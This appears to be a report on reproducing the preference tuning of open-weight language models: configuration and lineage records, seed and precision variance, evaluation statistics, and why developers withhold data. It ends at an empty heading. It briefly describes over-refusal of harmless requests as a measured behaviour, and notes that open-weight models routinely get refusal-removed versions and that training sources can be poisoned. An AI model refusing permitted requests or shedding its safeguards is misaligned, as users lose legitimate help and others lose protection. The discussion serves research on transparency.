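In Interconnects' *Frontier post-training recipe review with Finbarr Timbers*, Timbers says that Olmo 3 still uses DPO but nearly all other leading recipes now incorporate preferences through reinforcement learning. Reproducing a typical 2026 model is therefore likely to depend less on a fixed dataset of preference pairs and more on graders, software and other models.

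### The configuration record

To rerun the training, outsiders need the exact values that the training program used at each stage. A table in a paper is a poor substitute for the configuration file, because the program also fills in default values that the researchers may never have considered.

| Part | What to record |
|---|---|
| Starting point | The exact checkpoints of the policy, reference, reward and value models |
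| Objective | The full formula, including how the code averages over tokens, answers and prompts |
| DPO | $\beta$, summed or averaged log-ratios, pairs per step, and number of passes through the data |
| PPO and GRPO | Drift penalty, clipping limits, $\gamma$ and $\lambda$, answers per prompt, passes per batch, and any scaling of rewards or advantages |
| Distillation | Teachers, routing rule, weight of each teacher, direction of the KL divergence, and tokens included |
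| Optimizer | Type, learning rate, schedule, warm-up and planned number of steps |
| Text handling | Prompt template, truncation, special tokens, length limit, and treatment of unfinished answers |
| Generation | Temperature, permitted age of answers, handling of interruptions, and numerical precision |
| Software | Code version, library versions, hardware and random seeds |
| Selection | Checkpoints compared, the deciding test, and the ingredients and proportions of any merge |

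Some settings change during a run, and the documentation should record the date or step number of each change. For example, NVIDIA raised the length limit from 48,000 to 64,000 tokens while training Nemotron 3 Ultra with verifiable rewards.

### The model family tree

Outsiders also need a family tree of the model's checkpoints, because the record for one stage doesn't show how the stages connect. The tree needs an entry for every checkpoint that contributed to the release, including its parent, its training and the other models involved. This is part of the tree for Nemotron 3 Ultra.

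| Checkpoint | Parent | Training |
|---|---|---|
| SFT model | Base model | Supervised fine-tuning |
| First student | SFT model | Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards in all areas |
| Software engineering teacher | Base model | Its own supervised fine-tuning, then two stages of reinforcement learning |
| Office-work teacher | SFT model | Training on another strong model's attempts at professional tasks |
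| Search teacher | "an Ultra checkpoint" | Supervised fine-tuning on searches with a limited memory |
| First distilled model | First student | Distillation from the first group of teachers |
| Later teachers | First distilled model | Further training in their own areas |
| Released model | First distilled model | Distillation from the later teachers and some from the first group |

The first student also served as the teacher for areas that had no specialist. The software engineering teacher branched off before the general SFT stage, so it is an exception to the rule that teachers and student share an SFT checkpoint.

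The search teacher's entry, "an Ultra checkpoint", could refer to the SFT model, the first student or a checkpoint between them, and this kind of ambiguity stops a rerun. A developer could remove it by publishing a unique name for each checkpoint and a checksum computed from its weights. Even without access to the checkpoints, outsiders would at least know which models they were missing.

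## Random variation, and how to tell whether a reproduction succeeded

If a developer publishes everything described so far, including a checksum of the final weights, an outsider who reruns the training will almost certainly get a different checksum, even if nobody has made a mistake. The outsider therefore needs another way to decide whether the rerun worked.

### Why the same recipe gives different weights

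Some of the variation is deliberate. A random seed sets the order in which training uses the preference pairs. Each update starts from the weights the last one produced, so a different order produces different final weights. In reinforcement learning, the seed also affects which answers the policy samples, and a different answer changes the update, which affects the answers sampled later.

Publishing the seed helps only if the software uses it. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, trained small Qwen 2.5 models on maths problems with many methods, then found that a bug in the data-loading code had made runs with different seeds identical. When different seeds give exactly the same results, the cause is probably a bug rather than a stable method.

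Rounding causes the rest. Most models run in BF16, a 16-bit number format that can hold 1 and 1.0078 but nothing in between. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. If the two small numbers are added first, their sum is just over half the gap between 1 and 1.0078, so the total rounds up to 1.0078. If 1 comes second, each small number is lost in rounding and the total is 1. On a graphics processor, the order of additions depends on the hardware and on the batch size, which is the number of prompts processed together. The AI company Thinking Machines Lab attributes most of the inconsistency in hosted models to changing batch sizes (quoted in Willison, 2025).

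Yuan and colleagues measured how hardware and batch size affect a model's answers when sampling is switched off, so that the model always chooses its likeliest token. They ran four models on 12 combinations of processor type, number of processors and batch size. For a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, over 90% of the answers to a set of maths problems diverged somewhere in the 16-bit format BF16, against 2.2% in a 32-bit format. In one case, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% on one setup, but on another "have" led by 0.01 points. The model's accuracy on AIME 2024 had a standard deviation of 9.15 points across the 12 setups. This is an extreme case, because the answers are very long and the test has only 30 questions. On the larger MATH500 test, the standard deviation was about one point. The 32-bit format nearly eliminates the problem but doubles memory use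 and running time.

### Training-inference mismatch

Reinforcement learning usually involves two programs, one that generates answers quickly and one that computes the updates. They load the same weights but do the arithmetic differently, so they assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. Researchers call this training-inference mismatch. It matters because the update rule assumes that the policy being trained generated the answers.

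The average difference is small, but *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) reports tokens whose log-probabilities differed by nearly 1, making them about 2.7 times as likely in one program as in the other. Its researchers built a generator that matched the training program bit for bit, and trained Qwen3-30B-A3B on maths with each generator. With the ordinary generator, the reward on test problems fell from 0.293 to 0.067 after step 280, while with the matched one it reached 0.534. Qwen3-30B-A3B is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its parts. According to *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026), such models are affected more by the mismatch because a tiny numerical change can send a token through different parts. But the researchers also saw instability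 in a smaller model without this design.

Developers can correct for the mismatch, but the right correction depends on its cause. Li, Zhou and Lan (2026), in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, trained a 0.6-billion-parameter model on number puzzles for 40 steps. When the generator used low-precision arithmetic, the model solved 26.4% of new puzzles without a correction and 46.5% with a correction called score centering, which matched the result with an ordinary generator. When the generator instead kept using the initial weights, the model solved 12.2% with score centering and 32.0% with a different correction. The configuration record should therefore also include the correction the developer applied.

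### The price of exact repetition

Some setups allow exact repetition. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes changes to SGLang, a widely used generator, that make its arithmetic independent of batch size. Generation became 34.35% slower on average, compared with 61.5% for Thinking Machines Lab's earlier version. With matching settings in the training program, two GRPO runs of Qwen3-8B produced identical curves. As of September 2025, the method did not yet cover mixture-of-experts models or models split across more than two processors.

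A slowdown of a third would add more than nine days to a 28-day run like Olmo 3.1's. In exchange, an outsider could find the exact step at which a rerun departs from the original. That would be very useful for tracking down a missing setting, but it would not show whether the recipe works with another seed.

### How far apart runs end up

Researchers measure run-to-run variation by training several times and changing only the seed. *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) did this for DPO, as did Li. *CaveBench* (2026), a test of physical reasoning, covers two methods related to DPO, SimPO, which drops the reference model, and KTO, which learns from single answers marked good or bad. For reinforcement learning, *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) gives figures on code and *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026) gives figures on agents. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (Kirouane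 and Petrocheilos, 2026) used supervised fine-tuning to make models reason in Greek.

| Training | Source | Runs | Variation in score, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* | 3 | Standard deviation 0.3 to 0.5 |
| DPO, 1.5B model | Li | 5 | Standard deviation 2.3 |
| SimPO, 9B model | *CaveBench* | 2 | None (57.2 both times) |
| KTO, 9B model | *CaveBench* | 2 | 47.8 and 50.3 |
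| Reinforcement learning, 32B model | *Correctness vs Efficiency* | 3 | Standard deviation up to about 0.5 |
| Reinforcement learning, 7B model | *Correctness vs Efficiency* | 3 | Standard deviation 0.7 to 1.0 |
| Reinforcement learning, 8B agent | *OpenThoughts-Agent* | 3 | Largest gap 1.6 to 2.0 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Kirouane and Petrocheilos | 3 | 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 |

These figures come from different models and tests, and one of the three agent runs also used a different learning rate, so they can't be used to rank the methods. No single tolerance would suit every replication, because the spread ranges from almost nothing to nearly eight points. A replication that trains a new reward model is also subject to the seed effects described earlier.

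Two or three runs also give a poor estimate of the spread. If scores follow a normal distribution, the true standard deviation could plausibly be anywhere from half to six times the value measured from three runs. Li measured 0.61 points from three DPO runs and 2.27 from five at the same model size, and the two figures may well be compatible.

The Greek scores look less like steady jitter than like an occasional bad run. Before trying other seeds, Kirouane and Petrocheilos had spent weeks interpreting differences between recipes that were all smaller than 7.7 points. They then worked out how many runs of each recipe a fair comparison would need:

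$$n \approx 2\left(\frac{(1.96+1.28)\,\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between runs and $\Delta$ is the difference to detect, with a 90% chance of detecting it and a 5% chance of a false alarm. With $\sigma=4.4$, detecting a difference of 6.3 points takes about 11 runs of each recipe and detecting one of 3.2 points takes about 40, and they couldn't afford either number of runs.

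### A win rate on 805 prompts

AlpacaEval 2 has 805 prompts. As *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) describes it, a judge model compares each answer with one from GPT-4, and the win rate is the average probability that the judge prefers the tested model. Treating each verdict as a plain win or loss, a win rate near 50% has a 95% interval of

$$\pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.5\times 0.5}{805}} \approx \pm 0.035$$

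or 3.5 points either way. If a developer and an outsider each measured a win rate on their own random set of 805 prompts, the two could differ by $\sqrt{2}$ times as much, or about 4.9 points, by chance alone. Averaging probabilities gives somewhat narrower intervals, because a verdict of 0.6 is less extreme than a win.

Using the same prompts for both models helps, because both tend to win on the easy ones and lose on the hard ones. Let $q$ be the share of prompts on which exactly one of the two models wins, and $d$ the difference between their win rates. The interval for the difference is

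$$\pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{q-d^2}{805}}$$

If the two models' results were unrelated, $q$ would be about 0.5 and the interval would again be 4.9 points. The interval shrinks to 3.1 points if the models disagree on 20% of prompts, and to 2.2 points if they disagree on 10%. An outsider can't calculate $q$ from a published average, so they need the developer's verdict on every prompt, or the original weights so that they can test both models themselves.

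All of these intervals treat the two models as fixed and allow only for the choice of prompts. So do the error bars in *LSC-DPO* (Qu, Han and colleagues, 2026), which are calculated from individual verdicts. Suppose that retraining with a new seed moves a model's underlying win rate with a standard deviation of 2 points. Two single runs could then differ by 5.5 points from training alone, and by about 6.3 once the 3.1 points from prompts are included. Using more prompts would reduce only the 3.1 points. If each side trained five models and compared averages, the total would fall to at most 4.0 points.

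In this example, the best of five runs would on average score 2.3 points above their mean. If the developer reported only that run, even a perfect rerun would usually fall short of it. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) handles this well by listing the seed used during development separately from three fresh seeds, on which a new method beat SimPO by 3.45, 3.46 and 2.29 points.

### Stating a tolerance

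A good way to judge a reproduction is to fix a tolerance in advance, such as 5 points, and require the whole confidence interval for the difference between the two results to lie inside it. This is better than checking only that the difference is not statistically significant, because almost any reproduction would pass that check if the test were small enough. With 50 prompts on each side, two win rates can differ by nearly 20 points by chance.

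| New score minus original | 95% interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | −4.1 to 2.1 | Success |
| −1 | −7.3 to 5.3 | Undecided, so more runs or prompts are needed |
| −9 | −12.1 to −5.9 | Failure |

The tolerance has to suit the claim. If a developer says DPO raised the win rate by 4 points, a model that gained nothing would still fall within a tolerance of 5 points. For a replication, comparing the gains from preference tuning often makes more sense than comparing the final scores, because a different starting checkpoint or test setup can shift the scores before and after tuning in the same direction.

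A rerun needs a stricter test, and one used by Li and colleagues could be adapted. They trained the same model several times and measured the average KL divergence between the copies, which they called the noise floor. They then expressed every other model's distance from the copies as a multiple of that floor. If a developer published two checkpoints trained with different seeds, outsiders could make the same comparison on any prompts they chose.

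### Settings that move the score

Differences in testing can look like differences in training. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) tested nine open-weight reasoning models on maths, varying one setting at a time.

| Setting | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Temperature | Up to 15 points |
| Top-p, which restricts sampling to the likeliest tokens | Up to 8 points |
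| Computing cluster | Up to 8 points on AIME 2024 |
| Evaluation software | None for one model; 22.2 or 17.7 for another |
| No chat template | Consistently lower for chat models |
| Limit on answer length too low | Lower, because answers break off |

A chat template adds markers where each turn begins and may also insert a system prompt. In Yuan and colleagues' tests, the input for Qwen 2.5 included a line describing the model as Qwen and a helpful assistant, while the input for the DeepSeek models had no such line. An outsider who wrote the Qwen prompt by hand could easily leave that line out.

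The rule for extracting answers from a model's output can change its score more than training does. Li's 3-billion-parameter starting model scored 62.9% when the scoring program searched the text for the right number, but 10.7% when it accepted only answers in the requested format. DPO raised the stricter score to 14.4%, and better formatting alone could explain that gain.

For win rates, the record must also identify the judge and the opponent. *Less Data, Better Alignment* (2026) reports that a DPO model won 95.7% of comparisons on 805 prompts, and Qu and colleagues report 17.7% for one of theirs. Much of that gap comes from the opponent, which was an old OpenAI model in the first case and GPT-4 in the second. AlpacaEval 2 uses a specific version of GPT-4 as its judge, gpt-4-1106-preview, and using any other version changes the test. If the original judge is no longer available, the outsider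 can have a new one compare the original model with the reproduction.

Length control, a statistical adjustment for judges' preference for long answers, can change which method wins. For Qwen3-8B, Qu and colleagues report a raw win rate of 14.5% for CPO, another relative of DPO, and 13.1% for DPO. With length control, DPO leads 17.2% to 16.5%.

Overlap between training and test data is hard to spot because it can make a failed replication look successful. If an outsider's new prompts happen to include test questions, the score may match the original only because the model trained on those questions. The best protection is a test written after the training data was collected.

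### Retesting published gains

Hochlehnert and colleagues also retested the released weights of models that other teams had trained with reinforcement learning, to check the teams' claims. The Open-RS team, for example, had reported gains of 10 to 15 points on several tests. The original model averaged 28.7 on AIME 2024 over ten evaluation seeds, and the three Open-RS models averaged 28.9, 31.3 and 29.7, with standard deviations of about 5 to 8 points. Of the models built on that 1.5-billion-parameter original, only DeepScaleR had a robust gain across tests (37.0 on AIME 2024). Reinforcement learning on base models did produce significant gains.

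Hochlehnert and colleagues also suspected overfitting, because several gains were smaller on AIME 2025. FastCuRL led the original model by 7.6 points on AIME 2024 and by 4.7 on AIME 2025, but that 2.9-point drop is less than one question. The evidence for overfitting is weaker than the evidence that many gains were noise. They recommend at least ten evaluation seeds for tests this small. Those seeds vary the answers of one trained model, so they don't show what a second training run would have produced.

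Li's study, the nearest equivalent for preference tuning, compared DPO with 19 variants, training each five times on the same data. After a correction for making 19 comparisons, none was significantly better than plain DPO, and SimPO was 11.5 points worse. The best variant scored 4.1 points higher than DPO. By Kirouane and Petrocheilos's formula, five runs with DPO's spread can reliably detect only differences above about 4.7 points, even without the correction, so smaller improvements could have gone unnoticed. The preference pairs were also all about school maths. Still, a developer's claim that a new loss beats DPO by a point or two, based on one run of each, deserves little confidence.

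The ranking of methods can also depend on model size. SimPO was the worst of five methods at 1.5 billion parameters and the best at 7 billion. A replication that uses a small model to save money could therefore reverse the original result even if nobody made an error.

### Equal averages, different models

Comparing only headline scores can hide differences between runs. In *QLPO* (2026), three GRPO runs of one recipe had an average accuracy of 68.7 with a standard deviation of 0.5, but their answer length averaged 9,256 tokens with a standard deviation of 1,076. The two SimPO runs in *CaveBench* tied overall but differed by two points on problems with four events.

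Other behaviour can vary even more. In *Why2Speak* (2026), a measure related to the faithfulness of a model's reasoning was +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110 in three runs with the same reward. In one of Kirouane and Petrocheilos's comparisons, changing the seed cut the share of true statements that the model recognized as true from 84.7% to 17.3%. But all three of their repeated runs reasoned in Greek, so the habit they set out to teach was far more stable than the accuracy score. For political opinions, *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) found that DPO generally made results less sensitive to the seed.

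An average score can hide a change in refusals that users would notice at once. Suppose a safety test has equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests. The original model refuses 82% of the harmful ones and answers 98% of the harmless ones, for an average of 90%. The reproduction refuses 96% and answers 84%, which also averages 90%, but it refuses eight times as many harmless requests. A test of factual knowledge can miss sycophancy altogether, because such tests rarely include a user who insists on a wrong answer, and Blank and colleagues needed a separate test to find it.

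A reproduction should therefore have a tolerance for each behaviour that the developer makes claims about. The more behaviours an outsider checks, the more false alarms they should expect. With 20 independent checks, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, a faithful reproduction would fail at least one 64% of the time. Choosing the most important measures in advance, or using a stricter threshold as Li did, limits these false alarms.

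### The evaluation record

Some researchers already publish much of what outsiders need. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026), a study of online DPO, lists the judge's prompts, data splits, seeds, configuration files and the commands used to run the tests.

| Part | What to record |
|---|---|
| Models | The exact checkpoints, including the one from just before preference tuning |
| Training runs | The score for every seed, and how the developer chose the released run |
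| Input | Test version, chat template, system prompt and any worked examples |
| Generation | Temperature, top-p, length limit, answers per prompt and evaluation seeds |
| Computing | Software versions, commands, precision, batch size, and type and number of processors |
| Scoring | Code that reads the answers, or the judge's dated version and prompt, the opponent's answers, the order of presentation and any length control |
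| Results | Every answer and verdict, with scores by category |
| Behaviour | Refusals of harmful and harmless requests, answer length, sycophancy, and anything else the developer makes claims about |
| Overlap | The training data checked against each test, the method and the matches found |
| Uncertainty | Intervals, the kinds of variation they include, and the tolerance for each measure |

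## What open-weight developers disclose, and why they withhold the rest

Few open-weight developers publish anything close to the full set of records described so far. A typical release consists of the weights, a licence and a technical report or model card. The report may explain the methods well enough for rivals to adopt them, which helped multi-teacher distillation spread from Xiaomi to other developers in 2026. But developers usually withhold the preference pairs, the reward model or judge, the code and the checkpoints between stages, all of which are needed to rerun the tuning.

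A long technical report can still be little help with reproducing preference tuning. When the Beijing company Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3 on 27 July 2026, it also published a 47-page report that, according to The Indian Express, covers the training techniques, the obstacles Moonshot ran into and the infrastructure needed to run the model. Guidance on infrastructure is useful for a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, but outsiders can't learn from it which answers Moonshot trained the model to prefer.

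### What a description leaves open

Even a description of preference tuning can leave a replicator unsure how to reproduce it. *GLM-5* (2026), the technical report on an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, describes a stage of general reinforcement learning with rewards from fixed rules, outcome reward models and generative reward models. The developers note that outcome reward models give steady scores and make training efficient, but that a policy can exploit their mistakes more easily. They also added answers written by human experts, because models trained only on model-written text tended to become wordy and formulaic.

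Outsiders learn from this that expert writers helped to shape GLM-5's style, which they could not have learned from the weights. Repeating the step is harder, because the developers describe it as "exposing the model to human-written exemplars", which could refer to at least three procedures.

- Fine-tuning on the human answers would make their wording more likely.
- Using them as the preferred answers in DPO, with the model's own answers as the rejected ones, could push the model beyond the style of the human writers. Geng and colleagues saw this happen with bold headings.
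- Showing them to a judge as a reference might reward answers with the same content and leave the style alone.

Someone who knew the procedure and wanted to replicate it would still have to hire experts and give them prompts and instructions. If the experts, prompts or instructions differed from Zhipu's, the answers would differ too.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The broadest comparison of developers is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, a project of researchers at Stanford, Princeton and other universities. Its third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, each worth one point. The indicators cover how a company builds its flagship model, the model itself and how it is used. Two researchers scored each indicator separately and agreed 89.4% of the time. The companies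 could then respond, which raised their scores by about 10 points on average.

The final average was 41, down from 58 in 2024. Part of the fall may be due to changes in the test, since 55 of the indicators were new and the team had made several others stricter.

The five companies with open-weight flagship models fell into two groups. IBM (95) and AI21 Labs (66) averaged about 81, while DeepSeek (32), Meta (31) and Alibaba (26) averaged about 30. Writer was also fairly transparent, scoring 72, although it keeps its flagship model's weights closed.

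| Flagship model | Disclosed | Not disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Granite 3.3 (IBM) | Everything the index asks about data, computing and methods, including training code and instructions for human-made data | Overlap between training and test data |
| Jamba 1.6 (AI21 Labs) | The models it derives from, and code and prompts for its capability tests | Training code, and the size and composition of the data |
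| DeepSeek-R1 | Training stages, processor-hours, data size and sources of synthetic data | Training code, instructions for human-made data, and where to obtain the data |
| Llama 4 (Meta) | The models it derives from, processor-hours and data size | Training code, a full account of the stages, and instructions for human-made data |
| Qwen 3 (Alibaba) | The models it derives from, and data size | Training code, instructions for human-made data, and where to obtain the data |

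IBM was the only one of the 13 companies to release code that lets others train its model. No company, open or closed, adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its tests.

The gap between the two groups of open developers partly reflects which companies wrote their own reports for the index. Seven did, including IBM, AI21 Labs and Meta, and the index team compiled reports on the rest, including DeepSeek and Alibaba. Companies that wrote their own scored about twice as high on average, partly because they could reveal information outsiders could not have found. But Meta scored one point less than DeepSeek, even though it wrote its own report.

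Meta used to disclose much more. It scored 60 in 2024, when the index assessed Llama 2. It published no technical report for Llama 4, and it lost the points for disclosing its training stages, training objectives and instructions for creating data. The *Meta Transparency Report* from Stanford CRFM, the research centre that hosts the index, lists the main sources of new human-made data as "Not disclosed". The details given earlier about Meta's preference tuning all concern Llama 2 and Llama 3.

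### What DeepSeek disclosed about R1

DeepSeek disclosed the order of the training stages for R1, a reasoning model. It fine-tuned its base model on thousands of examples and then applied reinforcement learning to reasoning tasks. It used the resulting model to generate new examples, filtered them, combined them with older data and trained the base model again. It finished with reinforcement learning on prompts of all kinds.

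DeepSeek also reported that post-training took about 147,000 processor-hours, including the time for R1-Zero, a related model trained without the initial examples. At an assumed price of $2 an hour, repeating all of it would cost about $300,000, but outsiders couldn't start because they don't have the data or the training code.

According to the R1 paper, human annotators refined some of the first examples. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* records no information about where the annotators came from, what instructions they received or how much they earned, and gives R1 zero points for all three.

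### What the index can't measure

The point for training stages is fairly easy to earn. It requires a clear and complete description, but the index team's sample answer is a list of five stages, one of which is just "RLHF". Huang and colleagues needed 25 implementation details to reproduce a single RLHF project. The point for instructions is much harder to earn, because the company has to publish the instructions it gave to its annotators or vendor.

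A company can also earn some points, including the one for labour practices, by stating that it doesn't know the answer. This is reasonable for a transparency index, since admitting a gap is better than hiding it, but it doesn't help anyone trying to hire similar annotators.

None of the 100 indicators deals specifically with preference pairs, reward models, training settings or intermediate checkpoints. A developer could publish every preference pair, the reward model and the checkpoint from just before preference tuning, but say nothing about its pretraining data. Outsiders who also had the code and settings could rerun most of the preference tuning. The developer would still fail the data replicability indicator, which requires a list of all publicly available training data and all data obtainable from third parties. So a low score doesn't prove that preference tuning is undocumented,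 nor does IBM's perfect score on data and methods prove that anyone can download its preference pairs.

The scores also describe models from 2025. No 2026 edition seems to have appeared, and several companies have since released open-weight models. The index scored Mistral on a closed model, so its 18 points don't apply to Mistral Large 4, a later open-weight model. Amazon, which scored 39 for a closed model, has released its first open-weight one, according to UA.News' *Amazon unveils open-weight AI model, Nvidia to expand model lineup* (2026). Amazon had acknowledged that it did not publicly disclose the information needed for 33 of the indicators for its closed model. Publishing weights directly satisfies only one indicator, so Amazon would need to do much more than release weights to score well.

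### Mozilla's review of sixteen releases

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reviews more recent models. In August 2026 Mozilla checked sixteen notable open releases against the Open Source Initiative's (OSI) definition of open source, and none included the data recipe that, according to Mozilla, the definition requires. These models matter because many people use open-weight models. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, eight of the ten most used models that month, by amount of text processed, were open-weight.

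The ten criteria Mozilla lists come from OSI's definition of open-source software. They cover matters such as redistribution, discrimination and licences, but none mentions training data. The index took its test of data replicability from OSI's separate definition of open-source AI, which does cover data. Mozilla's finding is plausible because it agrees with the index, but the AI definition is the right one to check it against.

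A failure on this test also doesn't show which data are missing, since a developer that withheld only its pretraining data would fail just as one that withheld everything would. A review of preference tuning would have to check each part separately, as the index does for some parts of the whole model.

### Competitive value

Open-weight developers rarely explain publicly why they withhold part of a recipe. The clearest explanations that Wan and colleagues collected come from Anthropic and Google, whose flagship models have closed weights. Anthropic's entry gives the same reason for 27 of the 100 indicators, which is that the information is proprietary and keeping it private protects competitive advantages and intellectual property.

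Google argued that competitors could work out its approach by combining the amount of computing power used with the number of parameters, the architecture and a summary of the training data, even if each detail might be harmless by itself.

The same reasoning applies to preference tuning, where a value of $\beta$ or the name of a distillation method means little by itself. Researchers need the full combination of settings and methods to replicate a recipe, and rivals need the same information to copy it. I don't see a way to write documentation that fully serves researchers without also helping rivals.

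The advantage of withholding varies from part to part, though. Labels from a judge model can cost far less than human comparisons from a vendor, so publishing them gives rivals little they couldn't buy. The advantage also shrinks with time, so a developer could release its preference data once a newer model has replaced the model trained on it.

Open-weight developers may also have a commercial reason to release the weights but not the preference data. Wei Sun, chief analyst at Counterpoint, suggests that open models can direct work to their developers' own cloud services and hardware, UA.News reports. That business depends on people running the model, which doesn't require the preference data. This motive is an inference, and no developer cited here gives it as a reason.

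A licence can protect some of the commercial value without secrecy. Under Kimi K3's licence, a company that sells access to language models and has annual revenue above $20 million must reach a separate agreement with Moonshot before using the model commercially. A developer could attach similar terms to preference data, but they would be harder to enforce because outsiders can see when a company offers Kimi K3 to customers, but not when it trains on someone else's preference pairs.

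The three highest scorers in the index, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses. Their scores weaken the argument of one company that declined to take part, which said this kind of transparency isn't appropriate for businesses that sell to other businesses. Wan and colleagues suggest that business customers want assurances about a model because they take on some of its risks.

### Vendor contracts and privacy

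Developers often buy preference data, and a contract may forbid them from sharing it. DeepSeek says it obtains proprietary datasets from outside providers under signed agreements. It doesn't say whether these agreements cover preference data or prevent disclosure, so contracts are only a possible explanation for what it withholds.

The index also generally gives a company the point if it explains that a contract forbids disclosure. DeepSeek received no points for disclosing either the sources of its licensed data or what it paid for them. It could have explained the gap, unless its contracts forbid even mentioning the restriction. For future data, a developer can negotiate the right to publish before signing a contract. Public datasets of human ratings, such as HelpSteer, show that collecting human judgements doesn't rule out releasing them.

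Privacy is a better reason to withhold some of the data. Prompts from real users can contain names, medical details or confidential work, and automatic filters miss some of this information. Deletion is also a problem. Wan and colleagues found that the privacy policies of Alibaba, Meta and several other companies don't explain whether or how the companies remove a user's data from the training data when asked to delete it. A developer can remove a conversation from its own files, but not from all the copies of a dataset that thousands of people have downloaded.

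Annotators have privacy interests too. Giving each annotator a consistent number in the file lets researchers study disagreements, but linking hundreds of judgements to one person could reveal their political or religious views.

These concerns justify withholding certain prompts and individual records, but developers can still publish instructions, pay, agreement rates and the number of votes per pair without identifying anyone. For example, the index's sample answer on labour practices describes an invented team in the United States paid $20 an hour and an invented vendor whose workers are in Kenya, but doesn't identify any worker. The reasons that Wan and colleagues report from Anthropic and Google don't include the privacy of annotators or users, so the privacy argument, too, comes mostly from observers.

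### Copyright and the dispute over distillation

Wan and colleagues infer that copyright lawsuits discourage companies from describing their training data. A list of sources could help future claimants, and settlements can be large. Anthropic paid $1.5 billion to settle *Bartz v. Anthropic*.

The danger is probably smaller for preference data than for pretraining data, because most preference pairs consist of questions and newly written answers. But a prompt that asks for a summary may contain a whole news article. A developer could replace the text of such prompts with a link and still publish the answers and the label, although an answer that closely follows the article may raise the same problem.

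Preference data carry a different legal risk when another company's model wrote the answers. Anthropic and US government officials have accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 by distilling American models, including Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. The officials distinguish legitimate distillation, a common technique, from large-scale extraction, which they regard as theft of intellectual property. The Indian Express reported the accusation without a response from Moonshot.

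Outsiders have little evidence for judging the accusation against Moonshot. Anthropic has more, because it can examine records of how customers used its models, but it also competes with Moonshot. A complete list of the models that wrote Kimi K3's training answers would resolve much of the question. If the accusation is true, that list would be the best evidence against Moonshot, so the company would have a strong reason to withhold it. But the list's absence doesn't show that the accusation is true, because developers who face no such accusation often withhold the same information.

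Similar answers from two models wouldn't settle the matter either, because a developer can train on another model's answers by accident. In a supplement to its paper on R1, DeepSeek acknowledged that some web pages in its pretraining data contained many answers from OpenAI's models, and that its base model may have learned from them indirectly. It said it had not deliberately included synthetic data from OpenAI in the last phase of pretraining. For the later stages, DeepSeek named its own models as sources of synthetic data. Stanford CRFM gave it the point for disclosing these sources, without certifying that the list was complete.

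If a developer withholds the names of the models that wrote answers for its preference data, accusers have less evidence to use against it, but it cannot rebut a false accusation. The Allen Institute named the closed OpenAI models that wrote or judged some of the preference data for Olmo 3. Such disclosure is easier for a developer that believes it was allowed to use those models.

### Misuse of safety data

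Safety training often uses pairs in which the prompt asks for something dangerous, the preferred answer refuses and the rejected answer complies. Publishing such pairs could do harm, because the rejected answers may contain dangerous instructions and because someone could reverse the labels and train a model to comply.

The second concern is weaker once a model's weights are public, because people already remove refusals without the original data. Peter Garraghan, founder of the security company Mindgard, said in CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* that every open-weight model has a version with its refusals removed. The concern about dangerous answers remains, but a developer could respond to it by publishing the refusals, the categories of request and the judge's rubric, and letting only vetted researchers see the rejected answers.

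Google also told the index team that details of training data could help attackers poison that data. If attackers know which websites or public datasets a developer uses, they can plant text there for the next model to learn from. This risk justifies caution about sources the developer will use again, but it is a weak reason to withhold a finished file of preference pairs, because an attacker can no longer change what the model learned from it. Publishing the file might even help, by letting outsiders look for poisoned examples that the developer missed.

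Meta has also cited security, but as a reason to withhold weights. It keeps Muse Wonder closed, a more advanced model than Muse Spark Open, its open-weight model for programming and agents. According to TechCentral.ie, Meta's Alexandr Wang said the company generally doesn't open its most advanced technology, for reasons of security and performance. That explains why outsiders can't download Muse Wonder, but not why they would lack the preference data for a model Meta has chosen to release.

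### The work of documentation

Documentation also takes time. One company declined to take part in Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), saying its team was too busy to prepare a report. Companies had four weeks to write one, with up to two more on request. Of the companies contacted, 30% agreed to submit reports, down from 74% the year before.

A company can decline to submit 100 answers for an index and still document its models well. NVIDIA declined, but its later report on Nemotron 3 Ultra was detailed enough to reconstruct much of the model's lineage. For reproducing preference tuning, a record of the training run is more useful than the index answers.

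Much of that record already exists during training. The program needs a configuration file to run, and it can save the code version, the seeds and the scores automatically. Preparing a release afterwards takes more work, because staff have to separate the code from the company's internal systems, check the data for private information and get approval from lawyers. The work is harder if nobody kept the record as training ran, because the people who chose the filters or wrote the judge prompts may have left or changed roles.

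IBM estimated that it spent $10 million on Granite 3 8B, including $2 million on post-training and related experiments. A few weeks of documentation work would add little to a project of that size. It could be a burden for a small team with a tight budget, which would do best to start with the files that need no cleaning, such as the configuration, judge prompts and annotator instructions.

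## Fully open releases and what outsiders learned from them

A few developers publish their preference pairs, code and intermediate checkpoints as well as their weights. Outsiders have used these releases to retrain models on altered data, trace unwanted behaviour to particular preference pairs, and find habits that the developers almost certainly did not mean to teach.

### What the packages contain

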